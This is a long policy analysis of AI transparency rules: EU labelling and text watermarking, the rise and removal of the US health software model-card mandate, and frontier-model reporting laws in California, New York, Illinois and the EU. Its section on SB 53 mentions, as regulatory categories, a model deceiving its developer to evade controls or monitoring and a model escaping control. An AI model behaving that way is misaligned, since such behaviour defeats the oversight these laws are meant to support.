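Since 2 August 2026, providers and deployers across the EU have been legally required to label AI content that looks authentic (Constantin, 2026, *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*). The only exception was a grace period for marking, which gave systems already on the market until 2 December. A system released on 3 August had to mark its output immediately. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, stresses that the grace period never covered chatbot notices or deepfake labels.

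The Commission proposed a six-month delay for marking, and CCIA Europe wanted six months more. Legislators gave companies four months in total. This is the clearest case in the omnibus of legislators moving away from an industry group's request, and the marking duty does need technical work.

#### How marking works

A marked file carries a signal that software can detect, but a reader may see nothing unless a website or app checks for the mark and displays a label. For images and video, the signal can be hidden in the pixels or attached to the file. Text is harder to mark. In one common method, the model uses a secret key to split the possible next words into two halves at every step, then slightly favours one half. Anyone with the key can count how often the text uses favoured words.

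By chance, about half the words in ordinary writing are favoured ones. Suppose the model raises the share to 60%. A 400-word article would then have 240 favoured words instead of about 200, and fewer than one ordinary article in 20,000 would score that high. A 25-word message would have 15 instead of 12 or 13, and about one ordinary message in five would score at least as high. Detection is therefore reliable for a long article but not for a short comment, and heavy editing or translation weakens the signal further.

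*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic set out in August how it would mark text from its Claude models. Experts rejected claims that such marks make AI writing worse. The announcement is evidence that the marking duty changed at least one large developer's plans, but it does not show how reliably anyone can detect the marks.

#### The code of practice and enforcement

The Act leaves the technical details of marking and labelling to a voluntary code of practice. The omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve the code by a formal legal act. The Commission now assesses whether following the code is adequate for compliance, and can impose common rules if it is not. A company that follows the code does not get the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would give. In late July, days before the Article 50 duties began, the Commission had only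 draft guidelines on them. Legislators considered this kind of uncertainty a reason to postpone the high-risk duties, but accepted some of it for Article 50.

The omnibus did deal with one gap in enforcement. It gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most systems that run on their developer's own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot from a large AI company, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The office can demand information, inspect premises and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities supervise most other companies, including an advertising agency that publishes a deepfake made with someone else's software. If the agency's government was late in setting up its authority, the agency may have had a duty since August with nobody to enforce it.

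Compliance is easy to check for some of these duties and hard for others. Anyone can open a chatbot and see whether it identifies itself as AI. Checking a mark requires the right detector. An unlabelled video may be genuine, or it may be a deepfake that should have been labelled, so counting labels can't show how many are missing.

There is little evidence yet on how widely companies comply, and the deadline for older systems passed only on 2 December. Reports of enforcement should be easier to find than they were in New York City, because the AI Office must publish its decisions on violations, including the company's name and any penalty.

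## Health software model cards: required in 2023, removed in 2026

In December 2023 the US health department finalized a rule, HTI-1, that required developers of certified health record software to describe the predictive tools they supplied. These descriptions are usually called model cards, and officials call the items in them "source attributes". Hospitals and doctors could see the cards from January 2025. A second rule, HTI-5, ends the requirement on December 28, 2026. Unlike Colorado's 2024 act and the EU's high-risk duties, this mandate was in operation for almost two years, so the argument over removing it was partly about whether anyone had used the information.

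### How a voluntary programme reached nearly every hospital

Electronic health record software stores patients' diagnoses, test results and prescriptions. The health department's Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a programme that certifies this software. Private bodies authorised by ONC check each product against the relevant criteria, which range from exchanging records with other hospitals to encrypting passwords. In May 2025 the programme covered 589 products from 444 developers.

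Certification is voluntary for developers, but Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals less if they don't use certified software. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use it, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), so a developer that lost certification would have lost most of its market. ONC also made decision support part of its definition of a basic health record system, which meant developers had to provide the cards if they wanted to sell hospitals a complete system.

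### What a card contained

HTI-1 applied to tools that learn patterns from training data and use them to support decisions, such as one that scores a patient's risk of returning to hospital. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) notes that the definition did not depend on how risky the tool was. Developers had to provide 31 attributes for each tool. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that users had to be able to read them in plain language, on screen or through a link.

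Besides disclosing information on the card, developers had a substantive duty to manage each tool's risks, for example by checking for biased or unreliable results and correcting them.

Beacon is a hypothetical tool, supplied by a developer of health record software, that warns nurses about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It scores each adult patient from 0 to 100 and sends an alert when the score reaches 60. The table lists the nine groups of attributes, with invented entries for Beacon.

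| Group | Number of attributes | Sample entries |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | The record developer built and funded Beacon; the score predicts sepsis within six hours |
| Purpose | 4 | For nurses and doctors treating adults on general wards; supports their judgement |
| Uses to avoid | 2 | Not for children or intensive care; less reliable for patients already on antibiotics |
| Development and inputs | 4 | Training data from 200,000 stays at three city hospitals, with few rural patients; inputs include age and vital signs but not race |
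| Fairness process | 2 | The developer compared missed cases by race and sex, then rebalanced the training data |
| Outside validation | 4 | A university tested Beacon on 10,000 stays at a suburban hospital |
| Performance | 5 | Beacon found 70% of cases in the developer's test and 50% in the university's; no study of its effect on deaths |
| Monitoring | 4 | Accuracy and fairness checks every six months; no results yet from this hospital |
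| Updates | 2 | Yearly retraining; correction of serious faults within 30 days |

In the university's test, 500 of the 10,000 patients had sepsis. Beacon flagged 1,000 patients, of whom 250 had it, so it missed half the cases and raised three false alarms for every correct alert. It found 199 of 375 cases among white patients (53%) and 51 of 125 among Black patients (41%).

A hospital committee could use these figures to reject Beacon, or to insist on testing it on the hospital's own patients first. The card is much less useful to a nurse who sees a score of 78, because she needs to know whether this patient has sepsis and can't learn that from 31 facts about the software.

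HTI-1 let developers mark some entries, such as outside validation, as unavailable. Even a missing entry could help a committee, which would learn that nobody had tested the tool elsewhere. But developers wrote the entries themselves, and developers sometimes exaggerate. The California Department of Justice (2026) points to a settlement between Texas and a health AI company over false claims about its products.

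### Tools without cards

Developers had to complete cards only for tools they supplied themselves. Mondaq's *ONC final rule on health data technology and interoperability focuses on AI* concludes that this probably included large language models that a certified developer supplied to support decisions. But a start-up outside the programme, or a university that had built its own tool, could sell a hospital a rival to Beacon without providing a card. The hospital's record software had to include fields for such tools' attributes, but no one had to fill them in.

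In April 2025 the EHR Association, which represents health record developers, told ONC that it was "simply unacceptable" to impose these duties on its members but not on other technology companies. ONC replied in its later proposal that it had no power to impose one policy on everyone. Requiring only some companies to disclose helped turn those companies against the mandate.

### Did anyone use the cards?

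Hospitals have had access to the cards since the start of 2025. The cards are inside hospitals' software, so outsiders can't count them or check how complete they are, which researchers could do with New York City's bias audits.

The office then called ASTP/ONC said in its HTI-5 proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed an attribute in a model card. It also had no public evidence that a card had led a hospital to drop a poor algorithm or test one on its own patients. But a nurse who opens a card leaves no public trace, and a committee that rejects a tool has little reason to announce it. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) asked what literature review or evaluation ONC had carried out.

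No published study appears to have measured how often people opened the mandatory cards or whether the cards changed what hospitals bought. The evidence that the two sides cited is less direct:

| Evidence | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' letter to ONC, April 2025 | Most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the attributes | Comes from the companies that paid for the cards, less than four months after the deadline |
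| California's inquiry into hospitals, begun in August 2022 | Many hospitals relied on vendors' assurances and knew little about how their models worked | Began more than two years before the cards were available |
| Coalition for Health AI survey, March 2025 | About 90% of more than 150 responses rated AI transparency as important | Surveyed members of a group that promotes responsible AI, and asked for opinions |
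| American Medical Association survey, published February 2025 | 78% of physicians said information on how an AI tool's performance is monitored would be useful; 72% said the same of performance and validation data | Asked what physicians wanted, not what they had read |

The coalition has also tried its own voluntary model cards in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente, according to the California Department of Justice. These trials are better evidence of demand than a survey because the health systems spent time on the cards, but they do not show whether the cards led to better decisions.

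#### Bedside clinicians and hospital committees

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different readers in mind. Developers said that few clinicians opened the cards during care, which is probably right. AMIA argues that the cards were mainly for the committees that evaluate AI for a whole health system and then advise staff on using it. It reports that health systems already ask vendors for model cards when considering a purchase. AMIA represents more than 6,000 informatics professionals, many of whom would know about this work, but its letter includes no figures.

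Clinicians can also benefit from model cards they never read. AMIA's physician members said they would distrust an AI tool if they could not see how its developer had trained it. Similarly, a driver may trust a car because experts can inspect its crash-test results, even if she never reads them.

California's letter describes an algorithm used across the country to select patients for extra care. In 2019 researchers found that it was much less likely to choose Black patients. It predicted how much a patient would cost, and its users treated this as a measure of how ill the patient was. Black patients had less access to care, so they cost less than equally sick white patients. A model card had to describe what a tool's output represented, and that entry might have led an attentive committee to ask why a tool for finding the sickest patients predicted spending. But the researchers discovered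 the problem from patient data, without a card, and a committee could have read the entry and missed its significance.

In HTI-1, ONC estimated that better choices of sepsis tools alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years. In the HTI-5 proposal, it said these benefits were not appearing. But one year was a short test, since hospitals don't replace their record systems or reopen contracts every year. The cards were probably rarely used at the bedside. Their use by committees mattered more, but nobody has measured it.

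### From 34 deletions to 14

ONC's HTI-5 proposal, published in December 2025, would have deleted 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, revised seven and left 19 unchanged. One of the revisions removed the model card and risk management duties for AI, and the final rule, released on October 26, 2026, also removes them. The final rule deletes only 14 criteria, revises seven and keeps 39 unchanged, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. In *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, Landi (2026) describes it as a significant retreat from the original plan.

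#### The agency's reasons

ONC's proposal linked the removal to President Trump's orders. HTI-1 had cited two Biden orders that Trump later revoked, one on racial equity and one on AI. In January 2025, Trump also ordered agencies to reconsider rules connected with Biden's AI policy. ONC acknowledged that it had proposed the cards more than six months before Biden signed the AI order, so they could not have originated with that order.

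ONC also said that clinicians didn't use the cards, the expected benefits had not appeared, developers found the requirement costly and harmful to innovation, and their competitors didn't have to meet it. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC argued in the final rule that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. ONC accepted that transparency had value but removed the requirement.

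#### The comments and California's objection

Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters on the cards wanted to keep them. Developers had asked ONC to drop the requirement, and the EHR Association (2026) welcomed the final rule for adopting several of its recommendations.

AMIA supported ONC's broader aim of reducing paperwork but called the removal of the cards premature. It said developers had already paid to build the system, and the remaining cost was mostly for maintaining the tools. AMIA wanted to know how ONC expected the tools to work, and how it expected clinicians to use them, if keeping them accurate and effective was now open to question.

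California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, answered ONC's reasons one by one. He argued that:

- a president's order does not excuse an agency from justifying its decision under the Administrative Procedure Act
- if doctors find the cards hard to use, ONC should improve them
- nearly all hospitals use certified software, so ONC's standards influence the whole industry even if some companies are outside the programme
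- hospitals would have more difficulty obeying discrimination law, because they would know less about the tools they bought.

Bonta's last argument is his strongest, because it concerns a problem that removal creates and doesn't depend on how many people opened a card. His evidence about whether the cards were useful is weaker. Hospitals told his office that they wanted to know more about vendors' models, but that doesn't show that the cards contained the information they needed. His legal argument would also be harder to win against the final rule, because ONC gave its own reasons in addition to relying on Trump's orders.

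Biden's reporting requirement for AI developers ended the day Trump revoked the order that created it. The model cards lasted another 23 months because ONC could remove them only through notice-and-comment rulemaking. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) received HTI-5 on October 28 and reported on it to congressional committees on November 16, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. Congress could still disapprove the rule under the Congressional Review Act, but it would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

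#### How much of the $1.55 billion comes from the cards

ONC estimates that HTI-5 as a whole will save $108.1 million a year, according to Pennic. The $1.55 billion figure is the present value of those savings if they continue forever, discounted at 7% a year. Dividing $108.1 million by 0.07 gives roughly the same total.

Neither figure separates the cards from the rest of the rule, but the proposal's estimates allow a rough calculation. ASTP/ONC expected deleting 32 of the 34 criteria to save between $37.9 million and $63.4 million a year. It later kept the 13 criteria on privacy and security, which accounted for $4.1 million to $8.1 million of those savings. Deleting all the other 19 would have saved at most $55.3 million a year. The agency had separately estimated the savings from ending usability tests, but kept those tests too.

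If the final rule used similar estimates, at least $52.8 million of the annual saving must come from changes other than deleting whole criteria. That is nearly half the total, or about $750 million of the $1.55 billion. These include changes to the cards and risk management, and a shorter list of the kinds of data that decision-support tools must be able to use. Lighter testing and reporting may also save money. The cards could therefore account for several hundred million dollars of the saving or much less.

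The estimates are uncertain. For each criterion, ONC took the hours developers had originally needed to meet it and assumed they spent a small percentage of that each year to stay certified. It had no published evidence for the percentages, so it set them using feedback and its own judgement. For example, it assumed that encrypting passwords and other login details had taken 50 to 100 hours per product and that upkeep took 11% of that, or 5.5 to 11 hours, each year. Across 581 products at $139 an hour, this gives a saving of $444,000 to $888,000.

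ONC also estimated only one cost for the proposal, which was $284,132 for people to read the rule. It did not include the time hospitals would spend asking vendors for information the cards had provided.

### Why the privacy and security criteria survived

The 13 privacy and security criteria require software to have features such as encryption, automatic logout and a log of who opened a patient's record. ONC proposed deleting them along with the model cards, and most commenters opposed both changes. ONC kept the security criteria and removed the cards. It had created both by rule and reconsidered both through the same procedure, so neither their legal form nor the number of objections explains why it removed only the cards.

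Nor do two of ONC's main arguments against the cards, because it had used similar ones against the security criteria:

| Argument | Cards | Privacy and security criteria |
|---|---|---|
| People don't use them | Clinicians rarely open them | Hospitals must have the features but may prefer other security products |
| Other laws cover the problem | FDA device rules and discrimination law | The federal health privacy law, HIPAA |
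| Outcome | Removed | Kept |

The argument about other laws was arguably stronger for the criteria ONC kept, because HIPAA's security rule applies to nearly every hospital, while many predictive tools are not subject to FDA review.

Cost is a better explanation. Deleting all 13 criteria would have saved about $7,000 to $14,000 per product each year. ONC first adopted security criteria in 2010, so many developers had built the features long ago. A model card, however, takes continuing work, because the developer has to update it as the tool changes and keep checking the tool's performance.

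The government also had its own use for some of the security features. Even in the proposal, ONC offered to keep the three audit log criteria because the logs could help investigators find health care fraud and abuse. Similarly, the requirement to report mortgage data became more secure once bank regulators relied on the data. Bonta said his office valued the model cards, but the federal government had no comparable need for them.

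Developers' preferences may also have mattered. Developers had campaigned against the cards, and the EHR Association said it was pleased that ONC had dropped some proposals that worried its members, though it did not name those proposals. If one of them was the proposal to remove the security criteria, then the companies subject to those criteria helped to keep them.

Politics probably contributed to the cards' removal. Trump had revoked the Biden orders that HTI-1 cited, while the security criteria had no connection with those orders. The cards were also much newer than the security criteria, but age alone did not protect a disclosure. HTI-5 also deletes the paragraphs containing ONC's requirement, which predates HTI-1, that some decision-support tools identify their developer, funding source and revision dates.

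Finally, a model card is useful only if someone reads it, whereas encryption protects patients even if nobody at the hospital knows it is there. Supporters of the cards therefore had to prove that people used them, after only a year and without access to hospitals' internal records. Employers defending insurers' price data had an easier task because they could point to money saved.

This one comparison can't show which of these differences was decisive. Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* reports that in December 2024 ONC corrected HTI-1 to apply privacy and security requirements to decision-support software, calling their absence "an oversight". From December 28, Beacon's developer won't have to tell hospitals how often Beacon is wrong, but because of that correction it must still keep patients' data secure.

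### What hospitals can still find out

#### FDA device rules

Some predictive tools count as medical devices, and the FDA can require their makers to show that they are safe and effective. But in 2016 Congress excluded from that category certain software that advises health professionals, provided they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. The makers of such software may have to explain why it made a recommendation, but they don't have to give hospitals a standard set of test results. The FDA narrowed its oversight of decision-support software further in 2026, according to AMIA, which saw this as a reason to keep the model cards.

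#### The health nondiscrimination rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Its regulations require hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision-support tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination they create.

This duty falls on the hospital, while the developer has most of the information. Under HTI-1, Beacon's card would have listed age, but not race, among the data the tool used. From December 28, the hospital will have to ask the developer, and Section 1557 does not require the developer to produce a card. The duty is also narrower than HTI-1 was because it covers only discrimination, and a tool that misses half of all sepsis cases equally in every group may be dangerous without being discriminatory.

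#### State law

State laws can make hospitals responsible for how they use AI without ensuring they get information about it. In a 2025 advisory, Bonta warned that a California hospital could break the law by double-booking patients because software predicted they would miss their appointments. The University of California, San Francisco had found that one such model double-booked poorer and marginalised patients more often. To avoid this, a hospital needs to know how the model makes its predictions, but the advisory does not oblige the vendor to explain. Colorado's new law on automated decisions exempts hospitals from most of its duties.

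#### Contracts and local monitoring

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and ask for them again whenever a developer updates a model. Developers have already prepared cards for their existing tools, so providing them should take fairly little work at first. A contract could also go further than HTI-1 did, for example by covering a start-up's tools or letting the hospital cancel if accuracy falls below an agreed level.

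Hospitals can also keep their own records. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human reviewers then approved more than half of the rest, raising the approval rate to 84%. A hospital that logged Beacon's alerts and compared them with later diagnoses would learn how well the tool worked on its own patients, which a developer's card often can't show.

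Both approaches take staff and bargaining power. A large hospital group can refuse to buy a tool without a card and pay analysts to check the card. A small rural hospital may have only one record supplier and no staff to evaluate AI. AMIA worries that developers could start charging extra for features that certification used to guarantee, at prices such hospitals can't afford. Cards would then be least likely to reach the hospitals that most need them because they can't test the tools themselves.

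## Frontier model reporting laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU (2024–2026)

While federal agencies were dropping disclosure duties, three states added them for companies that build frontier models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow in January 2027, though Illinois's most demanding duties start a year later. The EU has had duties on general-purpose models since August 2025. All three state laws keep the threshold of 10^26 operations from Biden's AI order, which is no longer in force. The state laws came after a much stricter California bill that never became law.

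### SB 1047 and Newsom's veto

In 2024 state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Before training, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, a way to shut the model down completely and reasonable measures to prevent critical harm. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause such harm, and it could not have released the model if the risk was unreasonable. The attorney general could have held developers liable if models they directly controlled caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

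Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked him and said the bill would have stifled innovation.

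A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold and applies most of its duties only to companies with large revenues. His main objection to SB 1047 therefore applies to SB 53 at least as strongly. The difference was in what the bills required covered companies to do.

### The expert report

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of how California should govern frontier AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published in June 2025, recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Companies would publish information about their safety practices and testing, and whistleblowers and outside evaluators would have legal protection so that they could check it. Developers would also report harm that occurred after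 release. The report did not endorse any bill.

Bommasani and colleagues compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused cancer and concealed it. AI developers likewise know more than anyone else about the risks of their own models. A duty to publish risk assessments would make concealment harder, although a company could still avoid looking for risks it doesn't want to disclose.

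### How disclosure replaced testing, shutdown and liability

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, kept the first bill's aim of preventing catastrophes but dropped most of its measures for doing so. The table draws on the enacted text and on *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
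|---|---|---|
| Safety measures | Developers take reasonable measures to prevent critical harm | Developers publish and follow measures of their own choosing |
| Release | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Developers publish a report at release |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down the model | No duty |
| Outside audit | Required | None; developers describe any use of outside evaluators |
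| Cloud companies | Check whether customers plan to train a covered model | No duty |
| State oversight | A new board issues guidance and regulations | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $100 million in computing, the vetoed bill's penalties would have reached $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a repeat.

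Legislators also weakened SB 53 itself before passing it. Among other changes, they:

- removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million
- took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm
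- excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections
- made risk assessments for internal use confidential instead of public.

The change to internal-use assessments could matter more than the lower penalty. A company may use a model for its own research for months before releasing it, and the committee warned in its analysis that the most serious risks may appear in that period. Companies publish how they say they manage those risks but send the conclusions of their assessments only to the state.

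Removing the audits went against the expert report's advice to verify what companies say, and so did excluding contractors, because outside testers and auditors are often contractors. The Senate gave final approval 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

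#### Published safety frameworks

A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

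The framework must cover ten subjects, including the test results that would lead the company to treat a model as dangerous, its precautions for such a model, and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. The company must review the framework every year.

The developer also has to follow its framework, so the law regulates conduct to some extent as well as disclosure. If a developer promises to have outsiders test each model for biological risks and then skips the test, the attorney general can seek a penalty. But the developer chooses what to promise, and it can weaken a promise if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. A developer that promises less therefore has less legal exposure.

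#### Reports at release

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. It can put all this in the "system card", the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

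Developers may redact trade secrets and information whose publication would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years.

#### Confidential summaries of internal use

Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They do this every three months unless they tell the office that they will follow another reasonable schedule. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

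#### Incident reports

All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law lists four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
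- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this results in death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Under this law, deception by the model is the only kind of incident that can be reportable before anyone is harmed. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights but had not yet used them to hurt anyone, the developer would not have to report the theft. The office might then learn of it only after an attack, too late to warn likely targets.

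From January 2027, the office must give legislators and the governor an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Because the law covers so few developers, the office may have to leave out a lot of detail to keep readers from recognising the company involved.

#### False statements and whistleblowers

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither ban covers good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

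The law protects employees whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the employee who made the report every month and normally inform its directors every quarter. These protections partly make up for the lack of audits, since an employee may know that a published statement is false when outsiders can't tell.

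The million-dollar penalties apply only to large developers, and only the attorney general can seek them. The law also requires smaller frontier developers to publish transparency reports, but sets no fine for failing to do so.

### How the thresholds apply to one developer

A hypothetical company, Larkfield, uses 8 × 10^25 operations for a model's initial training and 3 × 10^25 for later fine-tuning. SB 53 counts both stages, so Larkfield's total is 1.1 × 10^26 and it is a frontier developer. The Commerce Department's abandoned rule did not specify whether to add such stages together.

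Its duties in 2027 depend on its revenue in 2026:

| Larkfield's situation | Status in 2027 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, $300 million in revenue | Frontier developer | Basic transparency report, incident reports, whistleblower protections |
| Same revenue, but a cloud company with $5 billion in revenue controls it | Large frontier developer | These, plus a framework, risk summaries and reports on internal use |
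| Independent, $600 million in revenue | Large frontier developer | The same full set |
| Any revenue, but it never fine-tuned the model | Not covered | None under the framework and reporting rules |

The cloud company matters because the law combines the revenues of companies under common control. In the last case, the model stays below the threshold at 8 × 10^25 operations, even if its abilities are as dangerous as a covered model's.

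Such cases may become more common as training methods improve, so California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions each year. Only legislators can adopt those changes, which protects companies from the agency expanding the law on its own but also slows the state's response.

Few companies are covered so far. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only three models exceeded 10^26 operations in May 2026, all from OpenAI or xAI. That may be an undercount, since some developers don't disclose how much computing they used and outsiders have to estimate it. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) also puts the current number at a few companies but says it could rise quickly by 2030.

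### New York rewrites the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished work on SB 53. The original version set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also protected whistleblowers, including contractors.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul wrote that the state's frontier AI bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She approved it in December 2025 on the condition that legislators pass amendments she had already negotiated with them, according to Davis Polk. She signed those amendments on March 27, 2026.

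The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's definitions and thresholds. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two laws' frameworks and transparency reports as identical. Legislators cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million and removed the whistleblower section. They also moved oversight from the attorney general to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, though the attorney general still brings cases for the main penalties.

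New York did keep some stricter features. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Large developers must file a statement of their ownership and contacts every two years and share the cost of running the new office. The office can also write rules that require more reporting, such as on what happened after an incident, so the law could become more demanding without another vote. California gave its agencies no comparable power.

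New York's revision was a rollback because legislators narrowed a mandate that Governor Hochul had just signed. Unlike Governor Polis in Colorado, Hochul settled the changes before she signed. The revision kept the core of the law and took about three months, so opponents had little time to campaign for deeper cuts.

### Illinois adds audits

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 on May 21, 2026, and the House passed it on May 29, according to Digital Policy Alert. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the yearly independent audit as the law's main advance on the other two laws.

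Under the Senate-passed version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor and the developer it audits may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer can require it to read them on site and take no copies. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

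If Larkfield's revenue first passed $500 million in 2027, it would become a large developer at the start of 2028 and have to undergo yearly audits from March 31, 90 days later.

An auditor checks whether a company has followed the law and its own framework, but does not have to decide whether the framework is strict enough or the model is safe, so a developer with weak commitments could pass every year. The audit should still make false claims riskier, because someone outside the company will have read the evidence behind them. A large AI developer also has less room than New York City's employers to decide that the law doesn't cover it, because the computing and revenue thresholds are numerical.

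Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 1, 2028 as the start date for both frameworks and audits. By then, developers will have been publishing frameworks in California for two years, but the audits will be new. Opponents have 18 months from the signing to try to remove the audit requirement before it takes effect.

### The EU's duties on general-purpose models

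The EU AI Act covers more models than the state laws. Article 53 applies to general-purpose models, which the Commission generally takes to mean those trained with more than 10^23 operations. Their providers must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build products on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content.

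Providers of some open-source models are exempt from the first two.

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The act presumes systemic risk when a model's training takes more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their risks, protect them against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. The version of Larkfield's model that took 8 × 10^25 operations would fall outside all three state frontier laws but be subject to all of these duties in the EU. CSIS counts about fifteen models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

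The EU's AI Act doesn't explain in detail how to carry out an evaluation or how soon to report an incident. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, supplies these details. It calls for developers of the most capable models to write a safety framework, as the state laws do. It also calls for them to use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find qualified experts. Companies argued that this went beyond the act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the work on technical risk mitigation, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

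The code's reporting deadlines depend on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. If model weights were stolen but nobody was injured, the developer could have to report the theft within five days in the EU but not have to report it in California.

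A company can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, but it must still follow the act and show in some other way that it complies. On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand documents, test models itself, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines for breaking these rules. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance.

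| Feature | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^23 for basic duties, 10^25 for systemic risk |
| Revenue threshold for full duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
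| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
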